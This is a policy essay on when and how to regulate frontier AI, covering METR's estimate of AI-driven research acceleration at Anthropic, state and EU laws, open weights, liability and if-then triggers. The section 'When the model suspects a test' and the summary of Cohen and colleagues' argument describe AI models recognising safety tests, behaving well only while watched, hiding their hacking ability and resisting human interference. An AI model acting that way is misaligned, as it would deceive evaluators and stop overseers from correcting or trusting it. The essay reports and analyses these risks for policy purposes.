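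METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times from Anthropic's version of a standard index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the same method gave only 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

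If AI progress doubles in speed, the technology changes as much during a two-year rulemaking as it used to in four years.

Readers cannot check the most important part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is respectable, because publishing a faster way to build AI would make regulation harder. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which is much more than Meta gave outsiders in the years before the 2021 leak.

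Anthropic's reports show why this access is useful. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR's updated review added that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly have passed that figure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

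When Anthropic's Mythos Preview model improved much faster than the earlier trend, the company credited human researchers. It acknowledged that its most direct evidence was "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly", as quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

A government could solve this by reading the evidence confidentially. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena it. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general unredacted safety protocols and audit reports, though not necessarily this kind of research data.

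### When the model suspects a test

Much of this evidence depends on the quality of the tests behind it, and reliable tests are becoming harder to run. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in British tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96 percent of cases.

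A model that detects signs of a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. But if a badly behaved model recognised nine in ten tests and behaved well in those, an inspector would learn as little from a good result as from the silence of a firm that hides nine in ten bad results.

This objection applies less to tests of ability. A model can pretend to be worse at hacking than it is, but it can't fake a successful break-in to a network, so the Zero Energy result still stands. Governments should now put less trust in reassuring results, which are the ones they need to rely on while they wait.

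### What real attackers did

Some evidence about AI emerges only through use, including use by attackers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

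The best count comes from Japan, where companies have had to report many data breaches to the privacy regulator since 2022. The regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the spring's daily rate. Investigators think many of the attacks involved AI, but the reports do not separate those from the rest, so it is unclear how much of the increase AI caused. Still, the reporting rule produced a clearer trend than any company's disclosure, even though legislators did not write it with frontier AI in mind.

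These attacks partly support Newsom's objection to SB 1047, since the bill would have done little about a cheap open model below its threshold. But the most alarming test results came from large developers' most capable models, which the bill targeted.

### Did the delay supply this evidence?

Most of this evidence would probably have appeared even if SB 1047 had become law. The bill would not have stopped developers from training large models or the British from testing them, and it would have required some of the records that METR and others had to negotiate for. The veto contributed evidence only where the bill would have prevented something from happening or locked a mistake into law.

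SB 1047's thresholds are a good candidate for such a mistake. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that they would have been poorly suited to classifying frontier models even a year later. In 2024 developers improved models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power. Soon afterwards they made large gains by letting models reason for longer before answering, which a count of training operations does not measure. Leicht makes the same criticism of the EU's AI Act, arguing that legislators repeatedly wrote rules for one generation of the technology and then found that it had changed.

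Newsom's criticism of SB 1047's initial definition was fair, but the bill would have had a state agency update the computing thresholds every year from 2027. After a year's delay, California kept the threshold he had criticised, 10²⁶ operations, in SB 53 and made it harder to revise, because a state department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass.

The delay improved the law's coverage of models that developers use only internally. SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and the accidents of 2026 happened largely during those activities. SB 53 requires the biggest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

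### How company policies became law

Developers wrote their own safety policies before any legislature required them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would each publish one. These policies generally describe dangerous abilities, how the company will test for them and what precautions it will take if a model has them.

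Legislators then made the frameworks compulsory. The table compares the vetoed bill with the laws that followed, as they stood in early December 2026.

| | SB 1047 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Required | Required | Required | Required by the code |
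| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | No, but the code generally expects outside evaluation |
| Limit on release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None | The developer must judge the risk acceptable |
| Largest fine | 10% of computing cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

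The laws enacted in California and New York require developers to publish a plan and follow it, but mostly let them decide what the plan contains. Both legislatures first passed a limit on releasing models, but the governors kept those limits from becoming law. New York's legislature passed its limit in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul secured amendments that removed it and brought the law close to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

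Signing Europe's voluntary code of practice is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the binding duties in the AI Act. Most leading Western developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

This is arguably only partial lock-in. Industry practice became the legal baseline, and a legislator who wants something stricter now has to explain why the existing law is not enough. But developers can easily change their frameworks, perhaps too easily. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its own policy and dropped a promise to hold back training if its safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and explain such changes but does not forbid them.

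State requirements have also become stricter. In July 2026, Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required such audits from 2026, two years earlier.

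The new rules have produced little public evidence so far. Any incident reports that developers have filed with California are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027.

### What Europe is waiting for

The European postponement described at the start moved the AI Act's duties for systems used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring, lending or marking exams, to December 2027. It moved the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2028. The dates for the duties on developers of general-purpose models did not change.

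The extra time was mainly for preparing to apply the law, not for studying harm. The Act sets broad requirements for firms, such as data quality and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. Those bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and several countries were late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the law. Firms faced duties without an agreed way to show that they had met them. The Commission's November 2025 proposal for a delay tied the start date to when the standards and guidance were ready, with a final date as a backstop. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which give firms more certainty but apply even if the standards are still unfinished.

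This makes the delay easier to defend than waiting for evidence of harm in general, because people know what is missing and roughly who has to produce it. It also shows that Europe can loosen a technology law quickly before it takes effect. The change took well under a year, far less time than correcting the rules on gene-edited plants. At that point, only firms that had already paid to comply depended on the postponed duties.

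### Models that nobody can recall

The clearest irreversible step in frontier AI is releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A company that keeps the weights private can quickly withdraw the model or add a safeguard, but once it publishes them, anyone can keep a copy, run it privately and train the safeguards away. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, under a licence that lets people modify and resell the model.

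Even SB 1047 could not have undone such a release, because its shutdown requirement covered only copies that the developer still controlled. This limit was a concession to developers who publish weights.

How much this matters depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months. If that gap held, a dangerous ability found in a British test in April would be permanently available on private computers by summer, before most legislatures could hold a hearing. The gap may be wider for some skills, and it may widen if Chinese developers lose access to advanced chips, but American state legislatures have little power over either.

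Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can study a model directly instead of through a company's website, and a supplier cannot cut off a business that runs its own copy. But the option-value argument for holding back a product applies more directly to open weights than to anything else in this case.

### Users, investors and campaign money

Entrenchment in the ordinary sense is also under way. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. But most of them depend much more on having some capable assistant than on any particular model. A rule that delayed the newest model by a few months would leave them with the one they were already using.

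Investors have more to lose if a regulator delays a product. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A company that loses money at this rate needs investors to believe in its next product. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, and if the sale goes ahead, many more people will have savings that lose value when a regulator blocks a product. The swaps dealers of the 1990s had similar influence in Washington, but they were already profitable.

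The industry has also organised politically. After the veto of SB 1047, Leicht (2024) warned in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the bill had left a "galvanized opposition" whose members knew each other and would be more effective next time. He thought safety advocates had used up their credibility too early, on harms that had not yet appeared, and would have done better to build institutions such as the British one. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI laws.

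But the industry was divided. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

### The votes went the other way

The Senate's rejection of a ban on state AI regulation in 2025 suggests that industry had not captured the politics of AI. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most such regulation as part of a large budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Leicht thinks the fight was much closer than the vote count suggests, and many of the senators cared more about children's safety or musicians' rights than about catastrophic risk. Still, the ban would have blocked SB 53 and the laws that followed. President Trump's later executive order against state rules did not stop Illinois from passing its own.

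Public opinion has not moved towards the AI industry as more people use its products, and AI now gets a kind of public attention that swaps never had before 2008. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said development was too fast, and 8 percent said it was too slow. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI had not decided many races, but that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those that favour safety rules had done well. It also said strong federal legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

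An administration that opposed regulation provided the best evidence that government could still act. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses these events alongside an executive order from the same month, which asks developers to let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order calls the arrangement voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement, but the article argues that it amounts to licensing in practice.

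In mid-2026 a government was able to take the best products of a leading company, Anthropic, off the market for 19 days, despite the company's users and investors, because Anthropic had not released the models' weights. The government had to use a law designed to control exports, much as American agencies had used their powers over plant pests to regulate genetically modified crops, and a court may yet decide that the law does not allow this.

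The arrangement has produced hardly any public evidence. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials may have learned a lot from early access to the models, but there is no published standard that a state legislator could consult to learn what the tests measure, or that a developer could use to check an order it thinks was a mistake.

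## How to time frontier AI rules: the competing proposals

AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. This is the Collingridge dilemma applied to a technology that changes unusually fast. The report makes no policy recommendations, so writers on every side can accept its description of the problem. They disagree about which mistake is harder to repair and who should gather evidence in the meantime.

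### Courts before statutes

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that lawmakers are "far more likely to err by acting rashly" than by waiting too long. Their main premise is that even badly drafted laws tend to stay once passed, because firms reorganise around them and people who earn a living from compliance defend them. A large state's mistakes can also spread to other states. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard, and potentially toxic flame retardants ended up almost everywhere before people understood the health risks.

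Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a new technology often protect the biggest companies. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify their users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor, stopped operating in the state.

Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on the common law, meaning the rules on negligence, defective products and defamation that judges have developed case by case. A court asks whether a company took reasonable care, and that question still applies when developers find a new way to train models. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no legislator could have predicted.

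If legislators insist on a statute, Dickinson and Frazier want it to have a sunset clause and a scheduled review of whether it worked. They also want a "sunrise" clause, which delays the law's start until a condition is met, such as the agency having staff who can judge the reports it will receive. They doubt that American politicians will write such laws, because voters reward visible action.

Europe's law on genetically modified crops is probably the best historical support for this position. Legislators wrote its definition before anyone in Europe sold such a crop, and took 36 years to make the first large exception to it.

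The weak point of this proposal is its reliance on courts, which can be slow. The first jury verdict against social media companies over how they designed their products for young people came almost 20 years after Facebook opened to teenagers, and many companies settled before their documents became public. Dickinson and Frazier reply that slowness can be a virtue if the alternative is locking in a mistake, which is a fair answer for harms that money can repair. For "truly novel, systemic risks" they accept targeted, temporary statutes on top of the common law, so much of their disagreement with advocates of early rules is about whether frontier AI already poses such risks.

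### Evidence first

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems, before they depart from existing law. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology companies and has helped fund campaigns against strict AI laws.

Casado's best evidence is a record of false alarms. Many people called GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, too dangerous to release, but companies later sold far more powerful language models with little effect on security. Others feared that faked videos would distort the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado saw no meaningful example of this. The early fears about recombinant DNA are a stronger precedent, because experts eventually agreed that the usual laboratory bacterium was harmless.

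But Casado doesn't say how much marginal risk would justify a law, or who should measure it. When he wrote, he could fairly complain that the discussion rested on hypotheticals. By December 2026 the British government had the results of its Zero Energy hacking test, but a legislator who accepts Casado's standard still has to decide whether the results meet it. The false alarm over GPT-2 is a reason to distrust forecasters, but it is little help in judging a model whose abilities testers have already measured.

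The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research organisation, recommends "strategic forbearance". Agencies would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, allow new uses through waivers and pilot programmes, and write specific rules once they had data. ICLE bases this on option value, the benefit of keeping choices open while learning more, but it treats the law as the irreversible step and pays much less attention to how hard it may be to reverse the spread of a product.

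ICLE models its proposal on a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power to license launches, investigate accidents and protect people on the ground. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and disclose their vehicles' safety records. But the FAA could not regulate the safety of the people on board until a set date, unless a serious incident occurred first. The disclosure rules and the exception for serious incidents made this delay much better designed than most of those in earlier sections.

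ICLE gives the law too much credit for helping to create an industry of reusable rockets and lunar landers, since the ban covered only rules about the people on board and most of those rockets carried satellites or cargo. The deadline has also been easy to move. Congress first set the ban to end in 2012, and by 2024 it had extended it to 2028. Few people fly to space, so experience accumulates slowly, and Congress could cite the lack of data each time it extended the ban.

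### The evidence itself is biased

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to Casado, among others, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that the existing evidence tends to be reassuring because of who produces it.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from it. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the researchers who study AI. Harms that are hard to measure attract less research than those that fit a standard test.

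Harms without precedent leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes made engineers too ready to dismiss warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each launch would still have a 39 percent chance of completing nine flights safely.

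Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for evidence with the tobacco industry's. They print 1965 congressional testimony next to a 2024 letter against California's frontier AI bill and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance is a good reason to check who is calling for evidence, but people with an interest in delay can still be right about the evidence.

The most useful part of "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because governments get better evidence through process rules.

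They list 15 goals of this kind. One is a government institute that studies AI. Nine are duties to register models or document things like risk assessments, security and computing power. Another would give officials access to the documents and the public access to edited versions, and another would let courts compare one developer's precautions with another's. The last three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had adopted only the institute. California's SB 53 and similar state laws have since added several.

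A duty to document also changes what a company knows. Lawyers often warn engineers not to write down a hazard, because a plaintiff may later find the memo. If the law requires a risk assessment, engineers have to record the hazard, and managers can no longer say they weren't told.

Casper and colleagues call the downside of some process rules "practically negligible". Dickinson and Frazier offer the best reply, citing the American environmental law that requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects. This is purely a process rule, yet one study may cost $250,000 to $2 million. The same law helped delay the relaxation of the recombinant DNA guidelines in the 1970s. Much of its burden arises because opponents can go to court and stop a project until the agency has studied it properly. A duty to send a report should be much cheaper if outsiders can't halt a model's release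 over a flaw in the paperwork.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about what companies volunteer when a government asks. It analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources.

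This finding counts against the fear that companies capture regulators by burying them in technical studies, at least through public comments. It also weakens the case for expecting the industry to volunteer what it knows. The study counted citations and could not observe private meetings or undisclosed test results. Researchers want more of that information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of broad agreement among AI researchers, says that governments could greatly help research by establishing reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence.

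### Preparing without restricting

Winter and Bullock (2026) propose in *Radical Optionality* that governments avoid restrictive rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to write them. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that its military uses will make some government oversight necessary, and that building the capacity for oversight takes years. If all this is true, a government that writes detailed rules today will probably get them wrong, and one that waits until the danger is obvious to start preparing will be too late.

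Most of the preparation consists of setting up ways to share information and securing experts. Developers would report sensitive material to a government office and publish the rest, and auditors would later check both. Winter and Bullock describe an abandoned American proposal under which about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. They want protection for employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. They also want better pay for government experts and perhaps a reserve of private specialists officials could call on in an emergency. They think even Britain's AI Security Institute, which has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, spends far less than is rational.

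One proposal would let agencies rather than legislatures define which models a law covers. Its example is SB 1047's cost threshold of $100 million. Within months of the bill's veto, DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature.

ICLE wants Congress to override state rules on how companies design and train models, so that companies don't face a patchwork of requirements. Winter and Bullock disagree sharply. They argue that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a broad ban on state rules would be hard to reverse and federal rules might never follow. Their argument is stronger, even by ICLE's own reasoning. If option value is a reason to postpone steps that are hard to undo, it is also a reason to postpone a law that forbids 50 states from acting.

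Advocates of delaying regulation contrast America's hands-off approach to the early internet with a 1992 law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete. The stock options market of the 1970s is a better precedent because the SEC had both the information and the power to halt the market's expansion.

A regulator with good information may still be unable to act on it, as happened with swaps after the General Accounting Office's warning in 1994. In the earlier illustrative model, most of Winter and Bullock's proposals raise *q*, the chance of discovering a harm, but do less to raise *r*, the chance of acting on it. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers because a government could abuse them, and cite the US Department of War's use of such powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. The risk of abuse is a serious reason, but the omission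 leaves a gap in a strategy meant to let governments respond decisively. Two months after their essay appeared, the Commerce Department filled that gap by using export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### Limits before the evidence is in

Advocates of binding limits base their argument on mistakes that nobody can correct afterwards. In 2024 Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and three colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, made this argument in *Science* about AI agents that learn to pursue a goal through long-term plans. A sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have reason to stop people from interfering with it, and might recognise a safety test and behave well until the test was over. A test realistic enough to fool the agent might also let it do harm. They concluded that governments should bar developers from building such agents and control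 the resources needed to build them.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement that goes further than this. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

Others make a more political case for acting soon. VandeHei (2026) complains in *Behind the Curtain* that the White House, Congress and the leading companies have made no serious effort to control AI, and argues that it is not too late to start. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* for public oversight of AI companies so that their decisions serve the public interest.

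The regulation of ozone-depleting gases is probably the best precedent for acting before damage is visible. Two chemists predicted in 1974 that gases from spray cans would destroy ozone. The United States banned most such sprays in 1978, and British scientists did not report the hole over Antarctica until 1985. The gases stay in the atmosphere for decades, so waiting for the hole to be discovered would have made the damage worse for a long time. But manufacturers could easily switch to other propellants, while developers who are told not to build advanced AI have no comparable substitute.

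One especially strong objection concerns definitions. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks what a pause on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the process of making better AI, would prohibit. Developers already use coding agents to speed up training systems, and they already have agents run experiments and pick the best result. Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, considers it more practical to require tests of internal models before developers use them to build successors, but asks who would set the criteria.

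The other objection, from Winter and Bullock, is that restricting AI research in democracies probably would not make a catastrophe less likely, since research would continue in authoritarian states. They add that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the benefits could be as large as the possible losses. They also consider an international ban politically unrealistic.

These objections are much weaker against a limit on one identifiable step. For example, publishing the weights of a model that failed a safety test on whether it helps people make biological weapons is easy to define and impossible to reverse. A rule against it would let developers keep working on the model. It would still not bind foreign developers, but it would stop the companies it covers from giving the model to everyone.

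### Five doublings in one rulemaking

Suppose an agency begins writing a rule in December 2026 and finishes in June 2028. Eighteen months would be quick by the SEC's standards.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. It estimates that the length of task the best models complete half the time, called the time horizon, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, eighteen months would bring five doublings, a 32-fold increase. The agency would have taken comments on models with time horizons of up to 27 hours, or three to four days' work, which public models reached in November 2026. If the trend continued, the time horizon would be 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work, by the time the rule was finished.

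The evidence behind a rule could go out of date this quickly, although models would not necessarily be 32 times as capable or as dangerous.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's figures for 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure can show how many times better one model is than another. If time horizons measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

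The trend also describes tasks with answers a computer can check. Models did worse when METR tested their judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A doubling time 10 percent longer or shorter would make the increase over 18 months about 23-fold or 47-fold instead of 32-fold. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

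Risk also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has and how well people defend themselves, and it may rise in jumps. Suppose a certain kind of cyberattack becomes possible once a model can finish a 200-hour task. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach that level in ten and a half months, so a rule that takes 18 months would be seven and a half months late. If the attack required a 2,000-hour task, models would need more than 22 months, and the same rule would be more than four months early. An agency therefore needs to estimate what a particular harm requires, as well as the doubling time, to know whether 18 months is too slow.

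### Who sees the signal, and who can act on it

Most of the proposals rely on the same five mechanisms, which differ in who notices a problem and how soon anyone can respond.

| Mechanism | Who sees the signal first | Time until somebody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Information duty | The developer, then the agency | Hours to weeks to report; longer to respond |
| If-then trigger | Whoever runs the test, usually the developer | Immediate, if the response is already law |
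| Sunset clause | Legislators, as the deadline approaches | Fixed in advance, often years |
| Scheduled review | The agency or an outside reviewer | The review date, plus the time to change the rule |
| Liability | The injured person | Usually years after the injury |

An information duty fails if the developer doesn't look for problems, as with the break-in that Anthropic overlooked for seven months. It also fails if the agency can't use what it receives, as with the early swaps reports. Only a handful of companies would report on frontier AI, so a common format should be easier to arrange than it was for swaps, but an agency would still need staff who can tell a good risk assessment from a bad one.

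If-then triggers are meant to deal with slow legislation. People agree in advance that a developer must take certain precautions if its model has a certain ability. Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. If a model can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer must also store the model securely enough to keep it from terrorists. If no model ever has the ability, the precautions never apply, so sceptics lose little by agreeing.

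Transformer argues that governments should make companies adopt such commitments and keep them, but should not yet dictate the content, because nobody knows enough about which abilities to test for. It argues for acting early because legislation might take another 24 months after a model crossed the threshold, which is almost seven doublings at METR's rate.

Voluntary triggers have already worked. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. When models can often recognise a test, a trigger that applies if danger cannot be ruled out is safer than one that requires proof of danger.

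A company can also rewrite its own trigger, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped a promise to hold back training. A trigger that permits action without requiring it may have no effect. The 2004 spaceflight law, for example, let the FAA write safety rules after a serious accident. A pilot died in a 2014 test flight, and ten years later the FAA still had no design rules to protect passengers.

Dickinson and Frazier value sunset clauses because they put the burden on people who want to keep a rule. But a legislature that struggles to pass anything will let good rules lapse as well as bad ones. American security rules for high-risk chemical plants expired in July 2023 after one senator blocked a renewal bill that the House of Representatives had passed 409 to 1. Sunset clauses are safest where a lapse would do little damage before legislators could restore the rule, so they are poorly suited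 to rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

Under scheduled review, a rule stays in force until somebody changes it, so it doesn't lapse suddenly. This works well if the reviewer can change the rule, as the National Institutes of Health could with its recombinant DNA guidelines. Under SB 53, a state department can only recommend changes. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a badly designed review can become "mere bureaucratic pageantry".

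Liability doesn't require legislators to forecast harms, and it gives injured people a reason to look for evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. Its main weakness with frontier AI is that the harm could exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets takes a 1 percent risk of an accident that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. It therefore has too little financial reason to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would eliminate the risk, even though society would gain a net $8 billion. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if insurers were willing to cover such losses.

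### Adaptive rules and rare disasters

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University, recommends combining several of these tools. It argues that regulators of a new technology start with little information and the technology keeps changing, so by default they should write rules that they update as they learn. Periodic and retrospective reviews would be planned from the start.

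This fits harms that appear gradually and leave time for correction. The paper treats "tail" risks, which are very unlikely but very large, as a separate problem. It advises regulators to specify each disaster in advance and work through how it might unfold, because no monitoring plan will cover a disaster that nobody has imagined. This is sensible, but a scenario is still a guess, and officials must decide how much to restrict based on it.

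The paper also predicts that people will react to a rule, for example by finding ways around it, as Australian teenagers did when they opened fake accounts. It therefore recommends that governments prepare to cope with harms as well as try to prevent them. For AI-assisted hacking, that would mean helping hospitals and water companies fix their software, which is worth doing even if every rule on developers fails.

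Adaptive regulation also has to keep up with the technology. Yearly reviews may be too infrequent, since at METR's rate the time horizon would grow about tenfold between reviews. A regulator could instead tie reviews to events, such as a model passing a particular test for the first time, and keep the yearly review in case nobody reports the event.
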